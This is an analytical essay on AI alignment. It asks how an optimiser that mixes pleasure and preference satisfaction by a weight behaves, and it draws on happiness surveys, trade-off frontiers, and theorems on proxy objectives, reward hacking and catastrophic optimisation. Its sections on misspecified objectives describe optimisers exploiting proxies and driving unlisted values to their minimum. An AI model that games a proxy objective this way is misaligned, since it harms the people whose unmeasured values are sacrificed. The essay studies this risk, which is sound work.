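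A commenter on Armstrong's September post described a similar problem with moral theories. Suppose someone fixes the exchange rate between theories while unsure how big the universe is. If it is bigger than expected, she will put almost all her effort into total utilitarianism, and if it is smaller, almost none. So a method can give sensible results for every outcome people have considered and still go badly wrong when the optimiser finds a new one.

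Setting the units by small, everyday trade-offs can keep extreme outcomes out of the calculation. In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader proposed treating one extra dollar as equally valuable on every theory, so that remote possibilities would not determine what anyone does today. In Armstrong's formula, the pleasure a dollar buys would then count as much as the preference satisfaction it buys. Armstrong objected that the value of the next dollar depends only on how a utility function behaves near the present situation, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. Still, an advantage of small trade-offs is that researchers can ask people about them.

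### What people say they would choose

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 adults reached by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one question, respondents compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life.

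Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, close to Tomasik's guess of 90% about himself. The disagreements were usually in the same direction. Among the Denver patients who answered both questions about the jobs, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that involved money or income, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

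Students most often chose against their own predicted happiness in the decisions they considered important. One such decision was between following their interests and pursuing a more practical career. Of the students who thought one option would make them happier, 35% said their interests would but chose the career, while only 3% did the opposite. Benjamin and colleagues also included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check on their method, and there students' choices conflicted with their predictions just 5% of the time.

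The Cornell students also rated how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other eleven raised this only to 41%. Some of those aspects still mattered. A one-point rise in predicted happiness was associated with a 0.46-point rise in how strongly a student favoured an option, compared with 0.12 for sense of purpose and 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness.

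This is good evidence that in ordinary life people mostly choose what they think will make them happy, and sometimes give up some happiness for something else. For most of these choices, an optimiser would choose the same option at almost any q. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may be wrong about what will make them happy. Asking the same people both questions may also have encouraged some of them to answer the two differently. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

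In a larger study, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) tried to estimate exchange rates directly. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They then asked more than 4,600 Americans to make a series of choices between two versions of their next four years, which differed on two to six of these aspects. For example, one option might leave the respondent much healthier, and the other somewhat freer to choose. A computer picked the aspects and the size of each difference at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each aspect contributed to people's choices.

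In personal decisions, family well-being ranked first out of 108, with a coefficient of 0.46, followed by family happiness and health. Being a good, moral person came fourth (0.40), having a meaningful life tenth (0.32), and life satisfaction eleventh. "How much of the time you feel happy", which is closer to Uh, came 31st, and freedom from pain 49th (0.24). These figures suggest that people value feeling good, but less than several other things.

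Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, reached a conclusion more favourable to happiness. They asked about 6,500 people in Britain and a similar number in the United States to choose between short descriptions of lives. In one choice, a person is satisfied with life but doesn't have enough money to get by, or has enough money but isn't satisfied. Paul Dolan describes the results in LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?*. Respondents strongly preferred happiness to income, children, a career and education, but about three in five preferred health to happiness. It made little difference whether the researchers asked which life people would choose or which was better. (Dolan himself is inclined to think that people ought not to care about anything that doesn't contribute to their happiness. His co-authors disagree.)

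The studies also conflict over which kind of happiness people value most. Adler and colleagues found that people prefer feeling good to being satisfied with life, whereas in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* life satisfaction ranked well above feeling happy. Differences in the questions may explain this. Adler and colleagues set happiness against a single other good, with each either present or absent. The other survey asked people to weigh abstract differences in up to six aspects. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that this made respondents more deliberative, and so made life satisfaction easier to consider than passing feelings. A designer who wanted a single exchange rate for Uh would get a higher one from Adler and colleagues' questions than from the other survey's.

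### What a survey could tell a designer

These surveys weigh happiness against the other things people want, whereas q weighs pleasure against all their wants taken together. Surveys could still give q a definite meaning.

Take the earlier formula for a person's full preferences, Up = V + a·Uh, where V covers everything she wants besides her own pleasure and a is how much she cares about that pleasure. Suppose a survey could reveal a. The designer could then scale the separate pleasure term by the same a, so that a point of pleasure counts there for exactly what she would give up to get it. The objective becomes

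U(q) = q(V + a·Uh) + (1−q)·a·Uh = qV + a·Uh

Doubling the units of Uh now halves a, so the optimiser's choices no longer depend on the units. The weight q is the fraction of her concern for everything besides pleasure that the optimiser shares. At 95%, it makes almost the same trade-offs as she would, while at 5% it gives her sister, the boat and her promises a twentieth of the weight she gives them. If she would give up at most one point of pleasure to keep a promise, the optimiser at 5% would give up at most a twentieth of a point. Armstrong describes 5% as a world where the AI follows people's preferences unless this makes them unhappy, which seems to overstate how far it would follow them.

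Surveys can't yet provide a reliable value for *a*, though. Respondents in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* gave weights near or below zero to power over others, social status and high relative income, although much other evidence suggests that people value status highly. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that respondents may have reported the preferences they would like to have. They see this as a possible advantage when judging what is good for people. A designer who wants to count considered judgements might agree, but one who wants to predict people's choices should be more worried.

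The exchange rate may also depend on how a person's life is going. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making someone happier would change their priorities. If it did, an optimiser that made people happier would also increase the weight they gave to happiness, and its designer would have to choose between their old and new exchange rates.

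### Beyond ordinary choices

An optimiser may also be able to reach outcomes that none of the respondents considered. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* estimates marginal utilities, the values of small changes from a person's present situation. Benjamin and colleagues warn that these values may change as that person's life changes, and that people's answers may be less reliable for distant and unfamiliar situations. Someone can say with reasonable confidence whether she would accept a bit more stress for a better relationship with her brother, but she would find it much harder to say what she would give up for a feeling a hundred times better than any she has had.

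Using such weights far from where researchers measured them causes errors that are especially dangerous in the hands of an optimiser. Suppose a person's real well-being is the square root of her happiness multiplied by her sense of purpose, and that both now stand at 4, so her well-being is 4. Near this point, an extra unit of either is worth half a unit of well-being, so an accurate survey would produce the index

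½ × happiness + ½ × purpose

Her score on the index is also 4. Suppose the optimiser finds an outcome with happiness at 20 and purpose at 0. The index rises to 10, but her real well-being falls to 0.

Benjamin and colleagues explain that this kind of error goes in only one direction if people prefer a balance of goods to an extreme. Under that assumption, a fall in the index always means the person is worse off, however far she has moved. When the index rises, she may be better off, worse off or neither, unless the change is small. A government that checks the index after a recession could therefore conclude that people were worse off if it had fallen. But an optimiser that maximises the index selects only outcomes where it rises, and the larger the changes it makes, the less reliably a rise shows that people are better off.

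Benjamin and colleagues recommend that governments repeat the survey regularly, much as they re-measure prices. An optimiser could similarly make small changes and ask people for new weights after each one. This should work well as long as the changes don't alter people's values. If each step also makes the woman a little fonder of sorting buttons, she will endorse the next step every time she is asked.

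## How the trade-off decides what a middle weight delivers

Even after a designer has settled the units, a weight of 5% on preferences might give people none of what they want or nearly three quarters of it. For any weight strictly between 0 and 1, the optimiser picks a point on the trade-off frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither pleasure nor preference satisfaction can rise unless the other falls. The frontier's shape determines which point the optimiser picks at a given weight.

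A commenter on *very different very adequate outcomes* asked Armstrong why 5% was not already close enough to 0 to be a disaster. Armstrong answered that the important thing is for each preference to get "some positive traction" in the future. Depending on the frontier, a weight of 5% can give people's preferences plenty of traction or none.

### One family of frontiers

Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and the frontier has the form

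Up^p + Uh^p = 1

When p is 1, the frontier is a straight line between the world with the most pleasure and the world with the most preference satisfaction. When p is larger, the frontier curves outwards, towards the unattainable point where both are at their maximum.

At any point on the curve, a small gain in preference satisfaction costs (Up/Uh)^(p−1) times as much pleasure. The optimiser will pay up to q/(1−q) units of pleasure for one unit of preference satisfaction, so it moves along the curve until the cost reaches that amount. For any p above 1, this gives

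Up/Uh = (q/(1−q))^(1/(p−1))

At q = 5%, the fraction q/(1−q) is 1/19, and the results differ enormously.

| p | Preferences at q = 5% | Pleasure at q = 5% | Each term at q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% of maximum | 100% | Any split scores the same |
| 2 | 5% | 99.9% | 71% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.6% | 93% |

At q = 95% the figures for preferences and pleasure change places.

A frontier like this arises when an optimiser divides fixed resources between two terms that each have diminishing returns. If a share r of the resources satisfies preferences to the degree r^(1/p), and the rest produces pleasure by the same rule, the possible outcomes form exactly this curve.

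When p = 1, one term can gain only at the other's expense, and at a constant rate. Suppose the woman with the leaking boat divides her evenings between repairs and rest. An evening of repairs gives her no pleasure, an evening of rest gets her nothing else she wants, and the hundredth evening of either is worth as much as the first. An optimiser that gives preferences a 5% weight would then assign no evenings to repairs.

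With p = 2 the trade-off is moderate. The first few evenings on the boat do the most good, so 1% of the resources achieves a tenth of what all of them would. Giving up the last 1% of her pleasure would satisfy 14% of her preferences. But at q = 5% the optimiser stops well before that point and uses less than 0.3% of the resources on what she wants.

With p = 10, satisfying her preferences mostly doesn't reduce her pleasure. She enjoys seeing her sister, and keeping her letters private doesn't affect her mood. Putting 1% of the resources towards her preferences now satisfies 63% of them, and giving up 1% of her pleasure satisfies 79%. At q = 5%, the optimiser puts 3.7% of the resources towards her preferences and satisfies 72% of them.

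Armstrong's description of life at 5%, in which the AI follows people's preferences unless this makes them unhappy, fits p = 10 well but not p = 2. At p = 2, the optimiser does not lower a person's pleasure from 99.9% to 99% of the maximum, even though this would nearly triple the satisfaction of her preferences and nobody would call her unhappy at 99%. As p grows, the frontier approaches a square corner, which is the case of the happy pill. Armstrong set that case aside, but his description of 5% is most accurate in worlds that resemble it.

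One can also ask how curved the frontier must be for his whole range to work. Suppose an adequate outcome has to provide at least half the maximum of each term. Every weight from 5% to 95% passes this test only if p is above about 5.3. At p = 2, only weights between roughly 37% and 63% pass. (Half the maximum is an arbitrary standard, and what it means for an actual life depends on where the designer put zero.)

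### When a middle weight gives an extreme outcome

The formula for the optimum breaks down at p = 1, because 1/(p−1) is then undefined. On the straight line Uh equals 1 − Up, so the objective becomes

U(q) = (1−q) + (2q−1)·Up

If q is above 50%, more preference satisfaction always raises the score, so the optimiser gives people everything they want and no pleasure. A designer who chose 51% because it sounded like a balanced compromise would therefore get the same world as one who chose 100%. If q is below 50%, the optimiser maximises pleasure and satisfies no preferences. At exactly 50%, every point on the line scores the same.

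The change is almost as abrupt when the frontier is very slightly curved. At p = 1.01, raising q from 49% to 51% raises preference satisfaction from about 2% of its maximum to about 98%. If p is below 1, the frontier bends inwards, compromises are worse still, and the optimiser goes to one end or the other at every weight. At p = 0.5, for example, an even compromise yields only a quarter of each term's maximum, as when someone keeps interrupting her rest to work on the boat and does neither properly.

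Armstrong gave a simple example of such a flip, though he was writing about uncertainty over which goal is right. A robot can stay where it is or move one square left or right each turn. One possible reward function gives 1 for every turn in the left square, and another gives 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left-hand reward being correct and 49.9% to the right-hand one. To maximise its expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever.

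Armstrong argued that this is optimal in a sense for both sides, even though it looks like an overreaction to a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Someone who cares only about the right square, and does not yet know which square the odds will favour, would prefer an even chance of getting every turn to a robot that shuttles between the ends and wastes turns in the middle.

Her reasoning is less comforting when applied to pleasure and preference, because both terms in Armstrong's formula matter to the same person, whereas only one reward function is correct in the robot's case. Armstrong told the commenter who questioned 5% that people have some of each and that no single value of q is the "true" one. The woman with the boat would still lose half of her values, and the fair chance that half had of winning would hardly console her.

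Still, if the weighted sum measured how good her life is, she would have no reason to complain, because no compromise on a straight frontier scores higher than the higher-scoring end. Armstrong concluded that people fear such outcomes because their values are not linear. He wrote that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. A designer who agrees can build diminishing returns into the two terms or replace the sum with another rule, such as a product or a minimum.

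### Diminishing returns and gains from trade

Armstrong tried the first of these remedies on the robot. He changed the rewards so that another turn in a square gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns the robot has already spent there. He also made later rewards count slightly less, so that an optimal policy exists. Although the returns diminish very slowly, the robot now keeps going back to both squares forever, whatever positive probabilities it assigns to the two reward functions.

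The robot can keep returning to the neglected square forever and still visit it very rarely. Suppose the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the logarithm is natural, the first turn in a square is worth 1, and travelling carries no penalty. The robot leaves the favoured square only when another turn there is worth less than a nineteenth of a turn in the neglected one, which happens after about 66 million turns. So weak diminishing returns give every preference some influence, but a person whose preferences have a low weight might die before the optimiser acts on them.

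Armstrong's other remedy was gains from trade, which he illustrated by adding two squares to the robot's world. One yields 0.7 per turn for the left-hand reward and 0.5 for the right-hand reward, and the other reverses these numbers. With a 50.1% weight on the left-hand reward, the first has an expected reward of 0.6, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes there and satisfies both reward functions in part. In human terms, this is like an activity that a person both wants to do and fairly enjoys. But the robot chooses a compromise square only at weights between 37.5% and 62.5%. At 5% or 95%, it would go to an extreme.

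Pursuing one objective can also harm the other. Armstrong replaced the two compromises with squares that give one reward function 1.5 and the other −0.1. A robot with 50.1% of its weight on the left-hand reward then chooses the square that is best for that reward, which leaves the right-hand reward lower than if the robot had done nothing. An optimiser that favoured preferences might similarly restore the boat faster by a method that kept its owner awake at night.

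According to Armstrong, if the frontier is nicely rounded, a middle outcome partly satisfies every reward function, and a small error in the weights has a small effect. If the frontier is flat, a small error can push the outcome to one end. He expected flat frontiers more often when two goals oppose each other than when they merely compete for resources. His example of opposed goals was keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering.

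By that standard, pleasure and preference satisfaction look fairly safe in ordinary life. The surveys by Benjamin and colleagues suggest that getting most of what they want reduces people's happiness only a little, if at all. But an optimiser that maximises a total across many minds could face a much straighter frontier. Pleasure and preference satisfaction may have diminishing returns within one person, but a second planet full of euphoric circuits or satisfied people would add as much to the total as the first. The optimiser would then have little reason to keep some of each.

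A designer may not know the shape of the trade-off in advance. One reader of Armstrong's argument pointed out that the rate at which returns diminish could be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would cause a milder version of the original problem. The reader also worried that averaging over several possible rates would not help much, because the functions that diminish most slowly would probably dominate. Another reader expected real frontiers to have both rounded and flat stretches. A small correction to a weight that works well on a rounded stretch could then make the outcome jump across a flat one.

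### What happens to values with no weight

At q = 0 and q = 1, one term disappears from the objective altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about such omissions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. They make three assumptions:

- The person's utility rises continuously with every attribute, and the objective rises continuously with every attribute it mentions.
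- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the optimiser maximises the objective and the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little without reducing the score, then use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute and raise the score. The original state therefore could not have been the maximum.

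To apply this to Armstrong's formula, we can again write a person's full preferences as V + a·Uh, where V is her other wants and a·Uh is her concern for her own pleasure. At q = 0, the objective leaves V out, and V falls to its minimum if the theorem's assumptions hold. This is worse than neglect, because the optimiser will frustrate any want whose satisfaction uses something that could produce pleasure. At q = 1, pleasure stays in the objective as long as a is positive, so the theorem applies only if a is zero, the case Armstrong had in mind when he warned that people's preferences might not always include pleasure. The theorem therefore supports his judgement that q = 0 is the more dangerous end.

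The theorem no longer applies to preferences once they have any positive weight, but a small weight may not satisfy them much. At q = 0.1%, preference satisfaction reaches 46% of its maximum when p = 10, 0.1% when p = 2 and zero when p = 1. When p = 1 the frontier is straight, and every weight below 50% has the same effect as leaving preferences out.

The damage may also come only after an initial improvement. In the comments on Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart*, a reader described someone whose utility is x + 2y, where x and y share resources and together cannot exceed 20. Because y has never varied, she doesn't realise that it matters and asks an optimiser for as much x as possible. At first x is 2 and y is 10, so her utility is 22. It rises to 30 as the optimiser uses up idle resources, then falls to 20 as it diverts all of y's resources to x. If x is pleasure and y is preference satisfaction,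 an objective that gave preferences a 40% weight would also end with x at 20 and y at 0.

Some values, such as Nozick's contact with reality or the goods on an objective list, appear in neither term. If nobody wants or enjoys such a good, and providing it takes any resources, the optimiser reduces it to the minimum at every q. People do want many of these things, so V protects them to some extent. V does not protect the interests of an animal that no person cares about, unless the designer counts the animal's own pleasure and preferences.

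In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, listing only two of four goods in the objective lowers the total. A website's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which is the p = 2 curve in four dimensions. If the objective included all four, each would reach 5, for a total of 20. If it includes only the first two, and the others can fall to zero, the first two reach about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.

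### How bad is the minimum?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that driving an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If the attribute was worth less than the resources it used, the person is better off without it, which is roughly how a hedonist sees preferences that bring no pleasure. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the result is definitely bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Optimising the incomplete objective then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

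These conditions typically hold when extra units of an attribute become less valuable, or harder to obtain, as it increases. The diminishing returns that help a lightly weighted value in Armstrong's example can therefore harm a value with no weight, because the optimiser keeps sacrificing it for nearly worthless additions to the listed goods.

In his forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but criticises Theorem 2 because it shows that things would go badly if an unmentioned attribute could fall low enough, without showing that it can. In Neth's example, a world's value is its happiness plus its beauty, the two compete for resources, and neither can fall below zero. Maximising happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a serious loss for a world that began with 3 units of each, but a slight improvement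 for one that began with 2 of each. Theorem 2 also does not apply to utility functions with a lower limit, such as a weighted sum of two terms that cannot go below zero.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they are now. Anyone who calls q = 0 a clear disaster presumably believes that people's preferences satisfy Actual Balance. A committed hedonist doesn't believe this, so the two can't settle their disagreement mathematically.

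Today's world is a stricter standard than Armstrong's comparison with a random goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses both kinds of comparison. It calls an AI harmful if people get less value with it than they would have without it. The harm is more catastrophic the further the value falls from that baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase causes only a slight fall. By this measure, an AI optimising a mixture of pleasure and preference could easily do better than one with a random goal and still be worse than having no AI.

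### Wrong weights and limited optimisers

Theorem 1 concerns objectives that omit something. Neth notes that an objective with the right terms but the wrong weights is a different kind of proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues, who call this error misweighting.

A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, covers both kinds of error. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy's score while lowering the true one. Suppose the right weight on preference satisfaction is 50% and the designer chose 60%. A change that adds 1 unit of preference satisfaction and removes 1.2 units of pleasure raises the score on the designer's objective by 0.12 and lowers the score on the true one by 0.1. Skalse and colleagues proved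 that if the AI has a rich enough range of policies, every proxy that ranks them differently from the true objective is hackable, unless one of the two treats all policies as equally good.

This result doesn't rule out good outcomes from middle weights. Hackability means that a harmful change exists, but the optimiser won't necessarily end up somewhere bad. On a rounded frontier, the optimum for 60% is close to the optimum for 50%. The theorem also doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. For example, if an optimiser can only restore the woman's boat or turn her into a button sorter, and it scores both by her original preferences, every weight above 4/11 ranks the two options correctly.

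Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable optimisers. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, as Armstrong's formula does. Under their assumptions, such an objective leads to catastrophe unless it contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer values. It has to identify enough acceptable outcomes to choose from, since any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

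Choosing q adds very little information of this kind. Nearly all of it would have to be in Up and Uh, so if both terms describe what people value poorly, mixing them in better proportions won't help much. But the main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which isn't true of pleasure or preference. Someone who hates being lonely in one possible future will probably hate it in most others. A second version of the theorem lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them, which is still a harsh assumption.

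Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to limit the damage. An optimiser can't harm unmentioned attributes if it has to keep them at their present levels, and people can keep gaining if they regularly update the list of attributes and the optimiser doesn't change the world too quickly. Neth objects that designers usually leave attributes out because they can't measure them, which makes it hard to hold those attributes constant or to know when to add them.

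Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the optimiser can be enough. However little information an objective may contain, some objective within that limit, optimised to some degree, leaves people better off on average than an AI that knows nothing about their values or its environment. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It guarantees that a suitable limit on optimisation exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

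## How much a wrong middle weight costs

Armstrong called every weight from 5% to 95% acceptable, meaning that none of them leads to disaster. But a weight that avoids disaster can still lose most of the value that people could have had.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, was the commenter who asked why 5% wasn't already too close to 0. He considered a case where q = 1 is correct, so only preferences matter, and an optimiser using q = 5% achieves half the preference satisfaction it could have. He argued that this would be equivalent to a 50% existential risk, meaning a 50% chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He asked whether Armstrong would call that adequate, or had some reason to expect a smaller loss.

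If extinction scores 0 and the best attainable future scores 1, a guaranteed future that scores 0.5 has the same expected value as a coin toss between extinction and the best future.

Armstrong, who thought no weight was the true one, replied that he found it hard to make sense of q = 1 being "correct". He added that losing something they value bothers people much more than getting more of it pleases them, which is partly why he thought a mixture represents them better than any single preference. This is a reason to avoid weights of 0 and 1, but it doesn't establish how much worse 5% is than 50%.

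Dai's objection also doesn't really depend on there being a true weight. The woman with the leaking boat might decide, after long thought, that she wants her preferences weighted at 95%. If the optimiser weights them at 5%, she loses something by her own standards, whether or not any fact about human nature makes those standards correct.

### The size of the loss

Her loss depends on the shape of the frontier. On the curves Up^p + Uh^p = 1, a larger p allows more pleasure and more preference satisfaction at the same time. The optimiser picks the point that scores highest under its own weight, and she then scores that point under hers.

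Take p = 2. At q = 5%, the optimiser gives her 99.9% of the maximum pleasure and 5.3% of the maximum preference satisfaction. At her own weight of 95%, this scores

0.95 × 0.053 + 0.05 × 0.999 ≈ 0.10

Her favourite point on the curve reverses the two percentages and scores 0.95, so she gets about a tenth of what she could have had.

| Weight she would choose | Weight the optimiser uses | Loss at p = 2 | Loss at p = 10 |
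|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 28% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| 95% | 50% | 26% | 5% |

The top row shows Dai's case. He suggested losing half the value only as an illustration, and on these curves that happens when p is about 5.3. His figure is therefore too low if pleasure and preferences conflict a good deal, and too high if they mostly go together.

A designer who has no idea what weight people would choose does best to use 50%. If people's weights all lie between 5% and 95%, a 50% weight means nobody loses more than 26% at p = 2, whereas choosing either end of the range could make someone lose 90%.

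The woman loses very little from a small error in the weight. If she would choose 50% and the optimiser uses 60%, she loses 2% at p = 2 and 0.2% at p = 10. The loss is small even on a straight frontier, where the outcome flips at 50%. If she would choose 49% and the optimiser uses 51%, she gets the opposite of the world she would choose, but she scores it at 0.49 rather than 0.51, so she loses only 4%. This is the best case for Armstrong's view that very different outcomes can all be adequate, but it doesn't cover large errors. On the same frontier, someone who would choose 95% and gets 5% loses 95%.

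The percentages also depend on which outcome scores zero, and Dai's comparison works only if zero is as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that a zero on preferences means people are alive but get nothing else they want, and that extinction scores −1 on preferences and 0 on pleasure. The 90% loss then falls to 45% because extinction is now further below the outcome the optimiser chooses. The optimiser still makes the same choice, and the woman likes it no better.

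Armstrong said that few people would risk the survival of the universe to shift q within the middle range. On the original scale, the woman should accept almost a 90% risk of extinction to move q from 5% to 95%. If she refuses even a 10% risk, either the formula doesn't describe how she values these worlds or she is underestimating what is at stake.

### Fragile values

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile as well as complicated. He thought there was more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would make the future worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery or love, but not about real discoveries or real lovers, would become its own experience machine. A mind that cared about everything except subjective experience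 would make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind was possible.

In each of these examples a value disappears completely, as it does when its weight is zero, so they don't show what happens to a value with a weight of 5%. Yudkowsky also thought that small errors in a value's *definition* could be ruinous. If it took 1,000 bytes to specify worthwhile happiness exactly, he expected the value of the resulting future to fall rapidly as those bytes mutated. But that kind of error would be in Up or Uh, so changing q wouldn't correct it.

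In 2024, Carlsmith examined a more general form of the idea, which holds that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised intensely for one will be nearly worthless to the other. He doubted that this is always true. An agent that wants at least one paperclip and an agent that wants as many as possible have different goals, but a universe full of paperclips satisfies both. Agents whose goals take few resources to satisfy can also avoid the problem by caring a little about what others value. When he tried to picture the futures that other people would consider ideal after reflection, he thought he would not be very surprised if they turned out to be pretty great by his standards.

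Carlsmith suggested that hedonism and preference satisfaction are similar enough that mild optimisation for either may lead to much the same behaviour, but that extreme optimisation would make the behaviour diverge. The similarity fits the surveys, in which people mostly chose what they expected to make them happiest. He called it an open question how extreme the optimisation has to be before the behaviour diverges, and wanted more rigorous work on when values are fragile at all.

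A reader of Carlsmith's essay proved that if the optimiser's objective is within ε of the true one for every outcome, the outcome it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one, as measured by the true objective. In the worst case, the optimiser overrates the outcome it chooses by ε and underrates the best outcome by ε. The reader concluded that approximation is harmless, and that the danger comes from objectives that are accurate for familiar outcomes but not for unfamiliar ones.

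An error in the weight is easy to express in these terms. If the right weight is q* and the optimiser uses q, their scores for an outcome differ by

U(q) − U(q*) = (q − q*)(Up − Uh)

A small error in the weight is guaranteed to cause only a small loss only if both terms stay within limits. If both run from 0 to 1, an error of one percentage point in the weight changes any score by at most 0.01, so choosing by the wrong weight loses at most 0.02. But if the optimiser learns to produce pleasure worth 1,000 on the same scale, the same error can change a score by about 10.

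### Is value linear or bounded?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes the most systematic case that good-looking futures can fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, as Dai did, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion people at any one time, who live wonderfully happy lives and can do almost anything they like that doesn't harm others. This sounds like a good version of what Armstrong hoped for from a middle weight, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views it could still lose most of the attainable value.

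Today, hedonists and defenders of preference satisfaction give similar advice, because money, education and health usually help people on either view. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of minds could make blissful beings with no friends or knowledge, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little. If it follows the wrong theory of well-being, it might waste nearly all its resources.

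Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is about 0.03. If the woman's life were worth Up × Uh, a weight of 5% and a weight of 95% would both lose 90% of the attainable value at p = 2 and 18% at p = 10. The ends of Armstrong's range would then lose substantial value even if q were not extreme.

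The most important assumption is how value grows with resources. On a *linear* view, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Getting close to the maximum would also require using the resources for almost exactly the right things. On a *bounded* view, value has an upper limit, and a future may get close to it without using all its resources in the best way.

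Suppose an optimiser has 1,000 units of resources. It can support ordinary happy people, who produce 10 units of good per unit of resource, or it can support whatever produces the most good, at 1,000 per unit. The totals are 10,000 and 1,000,000. On a linear view, choosing the people achieves 1% of the attainable value. Now suppose that a total of x is worth

x / (x + 1,000)

which can never exceed 1. The people's world then scores 0.91 and the other 0.999, so choosing the people loses only 9%. Raising the limit undoes this result. If the 1,000 in the formula becomes 100 million, both worlds are so far from the limit that value is nearly linear again, and the people's world is back to about 1%.

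This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill think many bounded views are linear in practice. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter. A bounded view avoids this only if its limit is low and applies to the difference that humanity itself makes.

Such a view also needs a rule for counting bad things. Suppose the people's world contains 1,000 units of suffering as well as its 10,000 units of good. Subtracting the suffering before applying the limit gives the world a score of 0.90. Applying the limit to each total separately and then subtracting gives 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, so the world no longer counts as mostly great. Armstrong's 95% world could also score poorly on this second method, because it satisfies preferences that cause a fair amount of unhappiness as long as the misery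 isn't huge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first method less plausible. It implies that if a future's enormous amounts of good and bad cancel out, adding one happy solar system can turn that future from no better than extinction into a mostly great one. They conclude that only a narrow range of views would make a mostly great future easy to reach.

Their argument for linear views relies on the claim that the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others. There is little direct evidence for this. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Even if these reports are accurate, they concern human brains rather than the as yet unbuilt minds that the claim is about.

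Armstrong's view of human values is much closer to the bounded one. He wrote that people don't feel that a trillion times as many people would be a trillion times better, and that as the population grows, people become more willing to give up further growth for other things. He also thought that the size of the future makes compromise easier, since satisfying a minor preference would take only a tiny fraction of the resources. He said people would find it bad if everyone lived in total poverty or under a vicious totalitarian regime, even if something else improved to compensate. Dai had already said that he didn't think his own values worked as Armstrong described, and Armstrong answered that he might not be typical.

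Dai's deeper worry was that some moral facts might not depend on what people want. If total hedonistic utilitarianism were true, and Armstrong's method devoted only a small fraction of the universe to it, Dai would call the result terrible. Armstrong was willing to add some assumptions of this kind to his synthesis and thought they would only move the result slightly, from one adequate outcome to another, but the difference could be enormous if value scales linearly with resources.

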